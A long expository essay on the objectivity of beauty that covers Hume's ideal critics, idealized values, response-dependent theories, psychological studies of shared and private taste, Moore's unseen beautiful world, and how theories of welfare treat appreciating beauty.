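Even if we set aside disagreements between people and ask only what Ana herself would enjoy if she were better informed and more practised, there may be no single answer. Suppose she could spend the next ten years studying either Baroque churches or Japanese gardens. If she studied the churches, she might come to find the gardens bare, and if she studied the gardens, she might come to find the churches overblown. She could have all of Hume's marks either way. She could study both, but then her taste might depend on which she studied first.

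*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) discusses this kind of problem for value in general. It examines the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, you would value it after some process of idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts and thinking about them calmly. Carlsmith finds the view attractive but doubts that you can use it to work out what to value.

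He compares people with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximize paperclips" written into it. You could make the robot far cleverer and then check that its goal was still the same. People have no written goal to check, only a jumble of desires, habits and convictions, and the idealisation is supposed to work out what their values are. So you can't choose the right process by requiring it to leave the person's values unchanged.

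More information might not help settle questions of taste. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This being can't explain to the present Carlsmith what is so good about that world, and he would rather have a field of happy puppies. If he were enhanced in the same way, he would come to prefer the machines, but it isn't clear whether he would have learned something or simply turned into a creature with alien tastes.

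When people change their minds about facts, we can often check whether they were right to. Carlsmith argues that we can't do this for values if the idealised person's attitudes are what make things valuable. Someone deciding which idealisation process to trust could rely on her present opinion, but that may be confused. She could instead rely on the opinion she would have after idealisation, but then she would need to know which idealisation to use. Carlsmith concludes that none of her hypothetical selves has authority over her unless she chooses to give it some.

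The best reply for a moderate objectivist is probably to make the weaker claim that a thing is definitely beautiful only if it would please Ana after *every* reasonable kind of training. Bach would presumably still beat the few notes that Budd threw together, while the question of churches or gardens would have no answer. Someone still has to decide which kinds of training are reasonable, but people who disagree about other things can agree that hitting Ana on the head isn't one of them.

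### Why care what ideal critics enjoy?

Even if everyone agreed on who the ideal critics are, a person who is happy with their own taste might not see why they should care about the critics' taste. Hume himself says that very inferior work pains someone who knows the best of its kind. A person who loves crude ballads might stop enjoying them after learning to be a true judge.

McGorrigan reports that the philosopher Jerrold Levinson thinks "the real problem" with Hume's account is why anyone should listen to the critics Hume relies on rather than to others. Levinson invents the word "izeal" for critics who meet some other, arbitrary set of conditions, such as being tall, owning dogs and having just had two glasses of wine. Izeal critics would like some works more than others, and one could define a standard of taste by their verdicts too.

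Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, works that appeal to many kinds of people within a culture, in other cultures, and centuries later. McGorrigan's example is *King Lear*, which audiences have watched for 400 years and which Akira Kurosawa turned into the Japanese film *Ran*. Levinson thinks the best explanation of such wide appeal is that these works have an unusual power to satisfy people. Ideal critics are the people best able to enjoy them. If such a critic recommends an unfamiliar play, that is a good sign the play has some of the same power, so the man with the ballads has a reason to try it.

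This also gives McGorrigan a way to identify ideal circumstances without assuming which works are beautiful. He starts from works that have had wide and lasting appeal, and asks what helps people enjoy them. Taking LSD doesn't count as an ideal circumstance just because it makes a film more fun. *The Wizard of Oz* might be wonderful on LSD, but so might *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, which many people consider the worst film ever made. Much of the enjoyment would come from the drug, so we could learn little about either film from it.

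Levinson explains why most people would gain something from listening to good critics, but not why everyone has to agree with them. His reason for taking critics' advice is a good one, but it resembles the reason for trusting a friend who knows a lot about restaurants. If someone has tried *King Lear* several times, with help, and still prefers ballads, the critics have given him no reason to think he *ought* to prefer the play. Perhaps he would get more pleasure from it after ten years of study, but he could reasonably choose to spend those years on something else.

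### If everyone loved grey boxes

Suppose somebody puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone love plain grey boxes and lose interest in sunsets. The boxes haven't changed, but people now cross continents to look at them. Have the boxes become beautiful?

One reply is that people on the drug are not in good conditions, just as Hume's man with a fever is not. That seems right if the drug makes them dizzy or makes grey look like gold. But suppose it changes only what pleases them, leaving their eyesight, attention and reasoning intact, and that the change is permanent and passes to their children. In time there will be experienced, unprejudiced critics of grey boxes who can spot a slightly crooked edge, and after a few centuries the best boxes will have passed the test of time. It is hard to say what is wrong with these critics, except that they don't like what we like.

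The answer then depends on whose responses the formula refers to. If *J* is fixed as people with the sensibilities that humans have now, the boxes don't become beautiful even though people come to love them, and sunsets are as beautiful as ever although nobody enjoys them. If *J* instead refers to whoever is around at the time, the boxes do become beautiful and sunsets stop being so.

Other properties that depend on responses don't settle which reading is better. If people evolved to enjoy the smell of rotten meat, it would be natural to say the smell was no longer nauseating, which suggests letting *J* vary. But if a drug made grass look red to everyone, many people would say the grass was still green and only looked red, which suggests fixing *J*.

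Letting *J* vary makes beauty too easy to produce. A council could make a dreary city beautiful by drugging its residents, without changing the city itself, and a machine that could change people's tastes could do the same. People could still object to a drug that would stop them loving sunsets, because they love sunsets now and don't want to stop. But they couldn't object that the world would contain less beauty afterwards, as many of them would want to.

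Fixing *J* lets them say it, but it gives present human taste a privilege that is hard to justify. Present taste is partly a product of evolution, and it is not obvious why evolution's results should count for more than the drug's. A philosopher born after the drug could fix *J* to the people of her own time too. She would say that grey boxes had always been beautiful and that her ancestors had been blind to them. She and we would be using different standards, so we wouldn't really contradict each other, although it would feel as if we did. The fixed reading could also be too conservative. If our descendants came to enjoy something that no present human could enjoy under any conditions, it would not count as beautiful, however much richer their experience was than ours.

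If only half the population drinks the water, neither "people now" nor "the people around at the time" picks out a group with a common taste. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes the general problem. If a valuable thing has to produce the response in everybody, then perhaps nothing is valuable, because nothing pleases everybody, and the theory would become an error theory. But if each group has its own standard, then nothing is simply valuable, only valuable-to-us or valuable-to-them.

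Egan avoids the problem by adopting a form of relativism. Roughly, someone who judges a thing valuable takes *herself* to be disposed to respond to it in the right way. People who make the same judgement about the boxes then have the same thought, but it may be true of one person and false of another. A woman who judges the boxes beautiful is wrong before she takes the drug and right afterwards. But she can't point to anything in the boxes that she had missed, unlike the listener who came to love Bach's fugues after noticing that the tune came back upside down.

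## How much do people agree about what is beautiful?

Psychologists measure agreement about beauty by asking many people to rate the same faces, pictures or sounds. People share about half of their taste in faces, and much less of their taste in art. These ratings are better evidence about disputes like Ana and Ben's than surveys of what people believe about objectivity, because they show what people like. But the results mean very little unless the experiment is designed in a particular way.

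### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Suppose a hundred people rate fifty photographs from 1 to 7. Their scores will vary for three main reasons:

- *Shared taste.* Almost everyone prefers the mountain lake to the multi-storey car park.
- *Private taste.* One rater loves car parks and would give this one a high score on any day of the week.
- *Noise.* Another rater was thinking about lunch and would give the lake a different score tomorrow.

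If each person rates each photograph only once, nobody can tell private taste from random error. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) imagines three faces whose average scores are 3, 4 and 5. Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7. She may find the third face more attractive than most people do, or she may have been careless. If she gives it a 7 again a week later, carelessness is a much less likely explanation.

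So each person has to rate everything at least twice. A researcher can then divide the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are, into a shared part, a private part and noise. Hönekopp leaves out the noise and calculates how much of the rest is private:

beholder index = private variance ÷ (private variance + shared variance)

The index is 0 if all lasting differences between scores come from shared taste, and 1 if they all come from private taste. If shared taste accounts for 0.3 of the variance, private taste for 0.5 and noise for 0.2, the index is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. If people had rated each item only once, the researcher would know that 0.3 was shared but couldn't separate private taste from noise in the other 0.7. The index could then be anywhere from 0, if the 0.7 were all noise, to 0.7, if it were all private taste.

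In this example, the correlation between two people's scores would be only 0.3. This agreement is somewhat stronger than it sounds, because the correlation between one person's scores on two occasions would be only 0.8, and that is roughly the highest correlation we could expect between two people.

Hönekopp points out that average scores become reliable whenever there are enough raters, even if the raters agree little with each other. If the scores of 80 people have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.10, their average scores will still have a correlation of about 0.90 with those of another 80 people, because private tastes cancel out in the average. Many psychologists were therefore wrong to conclude from the very reliable average scores of faces that people largely agree.

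Some people give low scores to everything. Jessica might score the three faces 1, 2 and 3. Either she uses the scale more strictly than other people or she finds all three faces less attractive. The basic index leaves out such differences, so Hönekopp also calculates a version that counts them as private taste.

### Faces

In each of Hönekopp's three experiments, people looked at faces for five seconds each, scored them from 1 to 7, and did the same again a week later.

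| Faces | Raters | Basic index | Index counting strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white | 31 white | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 20 Asian, 20 Black, 20 white | 10 Asian, 11 Black, 10 white | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 54 white | 100 students | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Private and shared taste were about equally strong. In the third experiment, people who gave higher scores overall also tended to look at the faces slightly longer. This suggests that they really did like the faces more, and that the basic index is somewhat too low.

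The index also depends heavily on which faces the researcher chooses. When Hönekopp recalculated it using only the middle half of the faces, whose average scores were similar, the index rose to 0.84. When he used only the most and least attractive quarters, it fell to 0.35. Private variance hardly changed, but shared variance was almost ten times as large in the second set as in the first.

Hume similarly observed that people treat all tastes as equal only when the works they are comparing are nearly equal in quality. The index would presumably be low for poets as unequal as Ogilby and Milton, but might be high for Bach and Mozart. So there is no single figure for how much people agree about faces, let alone about beauty. Hönekopp thinks a fair sample should cover the range of faces that people normally meet.

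*Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (Germine, Russell and colleagues, 2015) produced a similar figure from a much larger study, which collected ratings from more than 35,000 people through a website. According to Medical News Today, the researchers estimated that a person agrees roughly 50% with others about attractiveness.

People agree more on judgements that have a more obvious right answer. When people in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* rated unfamiliar faces for gender, their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the lasting variation was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Attractiveness was much closer to the pattern for dominance, with correlations of 0.74 and about 0.40 in Hönekopp's first experiment.

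However, attractiveness may not be the best test of beauty. Kant thought that pleasure in beauty doesn't depend on desire, but people who rate faces for attractiveness may well be thinking about whom they would like to meet.

### Nature and art

People agree less about the beauty of things humans have made than about the beauty of natural things. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared faces, natural landscapes, architecture and artworks. Participants rated how pleasing the images were and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), both tasks showed most agreement about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. Chamberlain, reviewing this work, puts agreement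 at 66% for faces and 29% for landscapes, so tastes still differed considerably even for landscapes.

When Vessel and colleagues had the same people judge landscapes and the outsides of buildings, they agreed with each other less about the buildings. Each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both, which suggests that people weren't simply more careless about buildings. Ana and Ben have picked a subject on which people normally disagree.

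In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used Hönekopp's method on 95 women, who rated how much they liked 100 abstract artworks and how attractive they found 100 faces. Private taste accounted for 75% of the lasting variation for the artworks and 40% for the faces. Leder and colleagues also told half the women to ignore their own taste and judge as other people would. This affected their ratings of faces more than of art, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what other people like in a face.

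Some newer studies have found even less agreement. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* asked people directly about the beauty of a large set of images. It attributes 19% of the variance to shared taste, 59% to private taste and 22% to noise, which gives an index of about 0.76. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that people's preferences in voices were also mostly their own, whichever measure of agreement the researchers used.

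It isn't clear why people agree more about nature. Vessel suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes have more consequences for everyday decisions, so people come to value similar features. This explains the lower agreement about paintings better than the lower agreement about architecture, because people live and work in buildings. Vessel and Rubin had earlier found more agreement about real-world scenes than about abstract images (46% against 20%, in Chamberlain's review). According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, they thought people's preferences depended on what the images meant to them. People would then agree more about a beach, which means much the same to most of them, than about an abstract pattern, which might remind one person of coral and another of a rash.

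If Hume is right about practice, people who know a lot about art should agree more than people who don't. *Warm, lively, rough?* compared art history students with psychology students, who scored about a third as high on a test of art knowledge. But its method didn't allow a test of whether the two groups differed in agreement by more than chance. Art history students also fall short of being true judges, so Hume's claim remains largely untested.

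### Where private taste comes from

Researchers can compare twins to find out whether people are born with their private tastes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half, and both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins' tastes are much more alike than fraternal twins', genes are probably responsible. If identical twins who grew up together still have different tastes, the cause is probably something that happened to only one of them.

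Germine and colleagues tested 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins on 200 faces, according to Marie Claire. They found that differences in taste came mostly from experiences particular to each person. *Social influences on the beautiful face* (Mind Hacks, 2008) describes research in which friends and relatives agreed about faces more than other people did, so the people we spend time with may also influence our taste. These findings make it more plausible that Ana's taste would depend on whether she had spent ten years on Baroque churches or on Japanese gardens.

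Twin studies can explain only *differences* between people. If a gene that everybody has makes people like symmetrical faces, it won't make any twin different from any other, so a twin study can't detect it. Twin studies therefore don't show that genes have little to do with shared taste.

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* extended the method to scenes and abstract images. Genes had a small effect on which images people preferred and a larger effect on how typical their taste was. For abstract images, however, the typicality of people's taste seemed to depend entirely on environment, including the family they grew up in.

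### Chords in the Amazon

People may agree about what is beautiful because they had similar upbringings. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or *consonant*, and others unpleasant, or *dissonant*, and scientists have often assumed that this preference is biological. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues tested that assumption in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016). They studied the Tsimane', a people in the Bolivian Amazon whose music has no harmony and who hear little Western music. They asked 64 Tsimane', 24 residents of La Paz, 26 residents of a small Bolivian town and 48 people in the United States to rate sounds on a four-point scale. The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, especially if they played an instrument. The residents of La Paz and the small town had a milder preference, and the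 Tsimane' had none.

The Tsimane' don't seem to have misunderstood the task. Like the other groups, they preferred laughs to gasps and disliked *roughness*, a harshness that people hear when two tones are very close in pitch. In a second study, the researchers made harmonies from recordings of Tsimane' songs. American musicians still preferred the consonant versions, although the songs were foreign to them, and 50 Tsimane' listeners still had no preference. The Tsimane' were worse than the Americans at telling whether a mistuned tone was one sound or two, but they did much better than chance. Even the third of them who did best on this test were indifferent to dissonance.

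McDermott and colleagues conclude that the preference for consonance is unlikely to be innate, but *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes some doubts about the study's methods and argues that a preference can vary between cultures and still have a shared biological basis. The common dislike of roughness gives this argument some support. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* (2023) reports that culture affects how people consciously judge rough intervals but not their automatic aversion to them. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that earlier research found Western and Japanese judgements of consonance to be very similar, but Western and Indian judgements much less so.

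These experiments come closer than the rating studies to testing whether people can still disagree when they all perceive everything there is to perceive. A follower of Hume could reply that the Tsimane' have had no practice with harmony. But practice might have created the Americans' preference without revealing anything about the chords.

### Does familiarity make people like a painting?

People often come to like something more just because they have encountered it repeatedly, even if they don't remember doing so. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*. Cutting (2003) argues that it helps to keep famous paintings famous. He matched each of 66 Impressionist pictures with another by the same artist, in a similar style and on a similar subject. He and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books in Cornell University's libraries. Students tended to prefer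 whichever picture of a pair appeared more often in the books, although in the first study they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Young children, who had presumably seen fewer reproductions, had no such tendency.

Students may prefer the more published pictures because publishers choose better pictures and students can see the difference. Cutting didn't believe this, but he looked for an effect of exposure that quality couldn't explain rather than trying to rule it out. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed the pictures on a screen for about two seconds each, without comment. The less published picture of each pair appeared four times and the more published one once. When 116 students then chose between them, they preferred the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% among earlier students who hadn't seen the slides.

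So a few seconds of exposure can probably change what people like. Quality may still matter, because Cutting had matched the pictures so closely that there may have been little difference in quality for the students to notice, just as there was little shared taste in Hönekopp's middling faces. Cutting assumes that the paintings in the *canon*, the body of work a culture most esteems, deserve to be there, but he thinks many others deserve it equally and were unlucky.

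If people like what they have often seen, and publishers and curators keep showing them what they like, a painting can stay famous for a century partly because it was famous to begin with. Lasting admiration, which is Hume's test of time, is then weaker evidence of quality than he supposed. This objection applies less when people in a country where nobody knew the work come to admire it too.

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), by the philosophers Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran, tests whether seeing bad paintings more often makes people like them more. The bad paintings were by Thomas Kinkade, an American known for sentimental scenes of glowing cottages, and the good ones were by the nineteenth-century British painter John Everett Millais. Big Think reports that 57 students saw 60 slides, 48 of them by Kinkade and 12 by Millais, some more often than others. Greater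 exposure made the students like the Kinkades less. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Kieran adds that they liked the Millais paintings more, and says this suggests that quality matters as well as familiarity.

The experiment is good evidence that exposure doesn't always increase liking, but much weaker evidence that badness caused the decrease. It compared only two painters, so any other difference between them could have caused it. Very sweet pictures might become tiresome quickly, as very sweet drinks do. Cutting mentions an earlier experiment with abstract paintings in which repetition increased or reduced liking depending on people's first reaction. If the students disliked Kinkade from the start, seeing more of his paintings could have strengthened their dislike whether or not the paintings were bad. The students also reported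 how much they *liked* the paintings, and people can like paintings that they think are bad.

In a later reply, Cutting accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and notes that overexposure is already a familiar effect. He still maintains that, all else being equal, people prefer the paintings they see more often.

Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, which critics had described in terms of badness and juvenile impulsiveness, in further online experiments. But they started to like his work, and dropped him because they thought they should have liked bad paintings less and less. This was reasonable if they had only misjudged Eloyan, but an experiment that excludes every painting people grow to like can't show that people grow to like bad paintings. A better test would have independent critics choose many good and bad paintings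 beforehand. No one appears to have published a direct replication of the Kinkade experiment, so it is only weak evidence.

### What agreement can and can't settle

Agreement about what is beautiful is not enough to show that beauty depends on objective features of things, a natural inference from these studies that Leder and colleagues describe. The inference is partly right, since people who agree about a landscape are presumably responding to the same water and trees. But as Chamberlain points out, they might agree because they have had similar experiences. They might also have inherited similar brains. Almost everyone likes sugar, but nobody concludes that it would be delicious if no creature could taste. Even if humans agreed perfectly, robust objectivists would still have to account for the creatures descended from vultures, who might agree just as perfectly about carcasses.

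Disagreement doesn't refute robust objectivism either. The beholder index measures how stable a difference between people is, and a stable difference may come from a repeated mistake. Suppose people guess the heights of buildings, and one man always overestimates the tall ones. His errors will count as private taste in the index, although the buildings have definite heights. Similarly, someone who never notices Icarus in Bruegel's painting may underrate it each time they rate it. Hönekopp's raters had five seconds for each face, and none of these studies gave people the years of practice and repeated attention that Hume thought necessary.

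The figures matter more to moderate objectivists, because their standard has to rest on responses that people share or would share in better conditions. They can reasonably hope for a standard that covers most of humanity where people already agree strongly, as they do about faces that differ greatly in attractiveness. But where private taste accounts for three-quarters of the lasting variation in judgments, they need a reason to think that better conditions would bring people closer to agreement. Without one, they can still say that some abstract paintings are better than others, but they should expect many comparisons to have no answer that holds for everyone.

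## Does beauty matter only through the lives of those who enjoy it?

People who agree that a valley is beautiful can still disagree about why its beauty matters. The natural answer is that people enjoy looking at it and their lives go better as a result. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought this answer was incomplete, because the valley's beauty would have some value even if nobody could ever see it. Philosophers who disagree with him still have to explain how beauty improves a life, and some of their explanations depend on whether beauty is objective.

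### Moore's two worlds

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued against Henry Sidgwick, who thought pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He expected people who considered the matter carefully to agree that beauty is worth pursuing only as far as it makes human beings happier or better, though he allowed that an artist may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them.

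Moore replied that he, for one, did think it rational. He asks readers to imagine a world with the mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars that they most admire, all in exquisite proportion. Then they should imagine the ugliest world they can, a single heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world and nobody ever could, so there is no one to enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world should exist. His argument is short:

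1. If nothing mattered in the end except human lives, it would make no difference which of the two worlds existed.
2. It would be better for the beautiful world to exist.
3. So something besides human lives matters in the end.

He adds that if you could do nothing better with your time, you would have a duty to make an unseen world more beautiful. He admits that the case is extreme. Any real choice also affects conscious beings, and he thinks some of those effects always matter more than beauty alone. He agrees that the beautiful world would be even better if people were there to enjoy it.

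The argument depends on the second premise, which Moore supports only by asking readers what they think. Sidgwick had considered a similar question and concluded the opposite, that material things have no value apart from conscious beings. He also observed that people value beauty roughly in proportion to the pleasure it gives, but this is weak evidence against Moore, because nearly all the beauty people have occasion to praise is seen by somebody.

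Moore's instructions may be impossible to follow. To imagine the mountains, you imagine how they look to someone standing in a particular place. You may also prefer the beautiful world only because you enjoy imagining it.

Moore has a good reply to the first worry. You can imagine a cave that nobody has ever entered. You picture it lit, but you aren't imagining that someone left a lamp there. The second worry is harder to answer, because his argument rests on the reader's preference, and the reader can't easily tell what that preference is for. It is also hard to believe, even for the sake of argument, that nobody could ever visit.

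The creatures descended from vultures, who find a carcass as lovely as humans find a meadow, strengthen the worry. They would presumably choose the heap of filth and feel just as sure of their choice. A robust objectivist can say they would be wrong. But if each species picks the world it would enjoy seeing, its answer to Moore's question may reflect only its tastes.

Moore himself soon retreated. In the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that the mere existence of beauty has a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the consciousness of it, and later that it has "little or no" value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), his original claim was among the most contested in the book, and he implicitly gave it up in *Ethics* (1912), where he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

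If an unseen world has negligible value rather than none, enough such worlds might together be worth more than any person's enjoyment, unless something stops their values from adding up. Moore's view that some effects on conscious beings always come first suggests that he would have resisted this conclusion, but he doesn't explain what would stop the values from adding up.

### Can something be beautiful but worth nothing?

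Moore uses the two worlds to ask what beauty is worth, which is a separate question from whether beauty is objective. People can agree that the unseen mountains are beautiful and still disagree about how much that beauty is worth.

If a thing is beautiful when certain judges *would* respond to it with delight in the right conditions, then the unseen mountains are beautiful, because good judges would love them. It doesn't follow that their beauty benefits anyone or anything. A loaf of bread on a lifeless planet is nourishing, because it would nourish anyone who ate it, but it does no good there. So a moderate objectivist can agree with Moore about which world is beautiful and with Sidgwick about what its beauty is worth. McGorrigan's version of the view lends itself to this position because it treats a painting's beauty as a power to give people valuable experiences, and it is hard to see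 what that power would be worth if nobody could ever have them.

Sidgwick's own remarks fit this position. He said that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from them. By contrast, in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), Moore applies "subjective" even to the view that some group of people *would* have a certain feeling towards beautiful things in certain circumstances. By that definition most moderate objectivists are subjectivists, but they can still call the unseen world beautiful.

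Robust objectivists can side with Sidgwick too. The number of stones on Mars doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, but nobody thinks it is worth anything in itself. Beauty could likewise be independent of minds and have no value until someone sees it. And a subjectivist could side with Moore up to a point, since she might want the beautiful world to exist for its own sake while believing that only her responses make it beautiful. So if someone prefers the beautiful world, we learn very little about what they think beauty is.

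Even Moore's own definition of beauty separates the question of whether beauty is objective from the question of whether it matters when nobody can enjoy it. He suggests that the beautiful is "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". He means this to be objective, because whether the contemplation would be good doesn't depend on whether particular people would feel admiration. By this definition, the unseen mountains are beautiful. But the definition places the good in the admiring contemplation, so it gives no reason to value mountains that nobody can admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also objects that the definition makes "it is good to contemplate beauty" close to a tautology.

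Beauty could be worth nothing by itself and still add a great deal to somebody's enjoyment of it. Moore held that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called this the principle of *organic unities*. The encyclopedia entry explains how it applies here. Let *a* be the value of admiring something beautiful, leaving aside whether the thing exists. Let *b* be the value of the beautiful thing's existing, and *c* the extra value when a person admires a beautiful thing that exists and causes the admiration. Then:

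value of admiring real beauty = *a* + *b* + *c*

Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 0 and *c* is 5. Admiring a real mountain range is then worth 7 in total, while having exactly the same experience in a perfect illusion is worth only 2. Moore asks readers to imagine a person who spends eternity among wonderful scenery and admirable friends, none of which exist. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and friends were real, even though both would feel the same to that person.

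If Moore is right about that, beauty could matter only through people's lives, but not only through their feelings. The theories of welfare disagree about this idea, which many people find more believable than the claim about unseen worlds.

### A masterpiece and a copy

A person's *welfare* is how well her life goes for her. Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon in London looking at Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* and loves the way the light falls on the faces. A month later she spends an afternoon in a hotel looking at what she knows is a student's copy. The student got the arrangement of the figures right, but the shadows are muddy and he put sugary highlights on the fruit. Ruth loves those highlights as much as she loved the light in the original, and she is just as delighted by the copy. Did the first afternoon do more for her welfare than the second?

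The two paintings delight Ruth equally, so if beauty is subjective, they are equally beautiful for her. But if beauty is objective, even in the moderate sense, we can suppose the original is much more beautiful than the copy.

It matters which features Ruth is enjoying. Moore points out that someone can look at a beautiful picture and see no beauty in it, because he misses the qualities that make it beautiful. If Ruth had cared only about the arrangement of the figures, she would have enjoyed the same thing twice, and an objectivist would have no special reason to think that the original benefited her more.

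Moore also distinguishes two ways of seeing beauty that isn't there. If the hotel lobby were so dark that Ruth admired the copy for having Caravaggio's light when it didn't, she would be making an *error of judgement*, a false belief about what is on the canvas. Moore thinks such an experience is still a great good, though it would be better if the belief were true. But if she sees the sugary highlights clearly and admires them as if they were beautiful, she is making an *error of taste*. Moore thinks this has no value beyond that of the feeling itself, and that it is usually bad when the thing admired is ugly. The highlights may be too bland to be ugly, so he needn't think Ruth's afternoon was bad for her or for anyone.

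A subjectivist can agree that there are errors of judgement, because there is a fact about where the student put the paint. But she can't say that Ruth is making an error of taste, because she thinks Ruth's delight settles whether the highlights are beautiful for Ruth. So the dispute about beauty matters for Ruth's welfare only if errors of taste affect it.

### Pleasure and desire

*Hedonists* think that welfare is pleasures minus pains. Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* defines pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of what it is like to have them. Ruth's two afternoons were equally pleasant, so a hedonist thinks they did her equal good. On this view, an error of taste harms her only if it leads to less pleasure later. Hooker describes an amateur detective who spends the last five years of her life on one case and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved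 it. Hedonists think that her failure didn't in itself make her life worse.

A hedonist might still advise Ruth to visit the Caravaggio again, on the grounds that the copy will soon bore her. But this is a prediction about pleasure, and it requires no view about what beauty is. If the copy would delight her for longer, the hedonist would have to recommend the copy.

Moore found this kind of conclusion incredible. If pleasure is all that matters, he objected, a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery is worth as much as someone else's equal delight in *King Lear*. The objection is strong for those who share his reaction, but it counts against hedonism rather than the hedonist's neutrality about beauty, since hedonists can accept the conclusion whether or not the play's beauty is objective.

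Other philosophers think that welfare consists in getting what you want, whether or not you find out that you have got it. What they should think about Ruth depends on which desires she has:

- She wants to enjoy herself. Both afternoons satisfy this desire equally.
- She wants to see the canvas that Caravaggio painted. Only the first afternoon satisfies this one, whatever the truth about beauty.
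- She wants to see something really beautiful, even if she can't tell the difference. If beauty is objective, the first afternoon gives her more of what she wants. If it is subjective, both do equally well.

If an error theorist is right that nothing is beautiful, then nothing could satisfy the last desire on either afternoon. So on this theory, the dispute affects welfare only for people who want beauty itself as well as the pleasure it gives them.

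This is also the theory on which unseen beauty is most likely to affect somebody's welfare. Suppose Ruth once read about a remote valley and wants it to stay beautiful, though she will never go there or hear of it again. Then a landslide buries it. On the simplest version of the theory, the landslide makes her life go worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a similar case to show that this is hard to believe. He imagines meeting a gravely ill stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. It seems odd to say that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

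One response is to count only desires about the person's own life. Hurka (2019) notes in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good* that most versions of the theory do something like this. The restriction excludes the desire about the valley but not Ruth's desire to see beautiful things for herself. Even the simplest version of the theory wouldn't support Moore's conclusion, because his two worlds would differ in value only if somebody wanted one of them to exist, and the value would lie in that person's getting what they wanted.

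A more general problem is that people can want strange things. Hooker mentions someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake, and someone who wants to turn on as many radios as possible. He thinks satisfying such a desire does the person no good in itself, apart from any pleasure it brings. If so, a person's well-being depends on what they want as well as whether they get it.

### Lists of good things

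*Objective list* theorists hold that several things make a life go better in their own right, and that at least some do so whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Parfit, whom Hooker credits with the name, included "the awareness of true beauty" among his examples. The legal philosopher John Finnis put "aesthetic experience" on his list of basic goods.

The two phrases could apply differently to Ruth. The word "true" requires that what she looks at be beautiful, not just that she delight in it. If beauty is objective, she gets more of Parfit's good in London than in the hotel, though "aesthetic experience" could describe both afternoons equally well. But if beauty is subjective, both paintings are truly beautiful for Ruth, so Parfit's phrase doesn't distinguish the afternoons either. The item then adds little to a list that already includes pleasure.

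Hooker's own list consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He leaves out the appreciation of beauty. To test whether something belongs on the list, he imagines two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life isn't better for the person, the candidate doesn't belong. If it is better, he asks whether the candidate explains the difference or whether some other good that accompanies it does.

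Applied to beauty, the test compares two lives Ruth could have, with equal amounts of everything on Hooker's list. In one she spends her free time looking at great paintings, and in the other she looks at mediocre copies that she enjoys just as much. Hooker asks whether judgements of beauty are like the judgement that pears are delicious, which he takes to be merely subjective. If judgements of beauty are also merely subjective, the two lives seem equally good, just as a lifelong lover of pears seems no better off than an equally contented lover of plums.

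If beauty is objective, the life with the great paintings may seem better, but beauty may not be the reason. To appreciate the Caravaggio properly, Ruth has to notice how the shadows direct her eye and how each disciple reacts, so perhaps that life seems better because she understands more in it. If we balance this by giving her extra knowledge of some other subject in the life with the copies, it is much less obvious that the first life is better. Beauty may still belong on the list, but objectivism alone isn't enough to put it there.

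### Enjoying what is good

Objective-list theories have the opposite problem from hedonism. Hurka explains that a purely objective theory allows a life to be extremely good even if the person living it feels no pleasure and wants none of what she has. Ruth could visit every great museum in Europe, correctly identify what is beautiful, and feel nothing. It is hard to believe that this would do her much good. Hedonism, though, seems to allow an ideal life to consist only of eating chocolate and rolling in mud if those pleasures are intense enough, which is also hard to believe.

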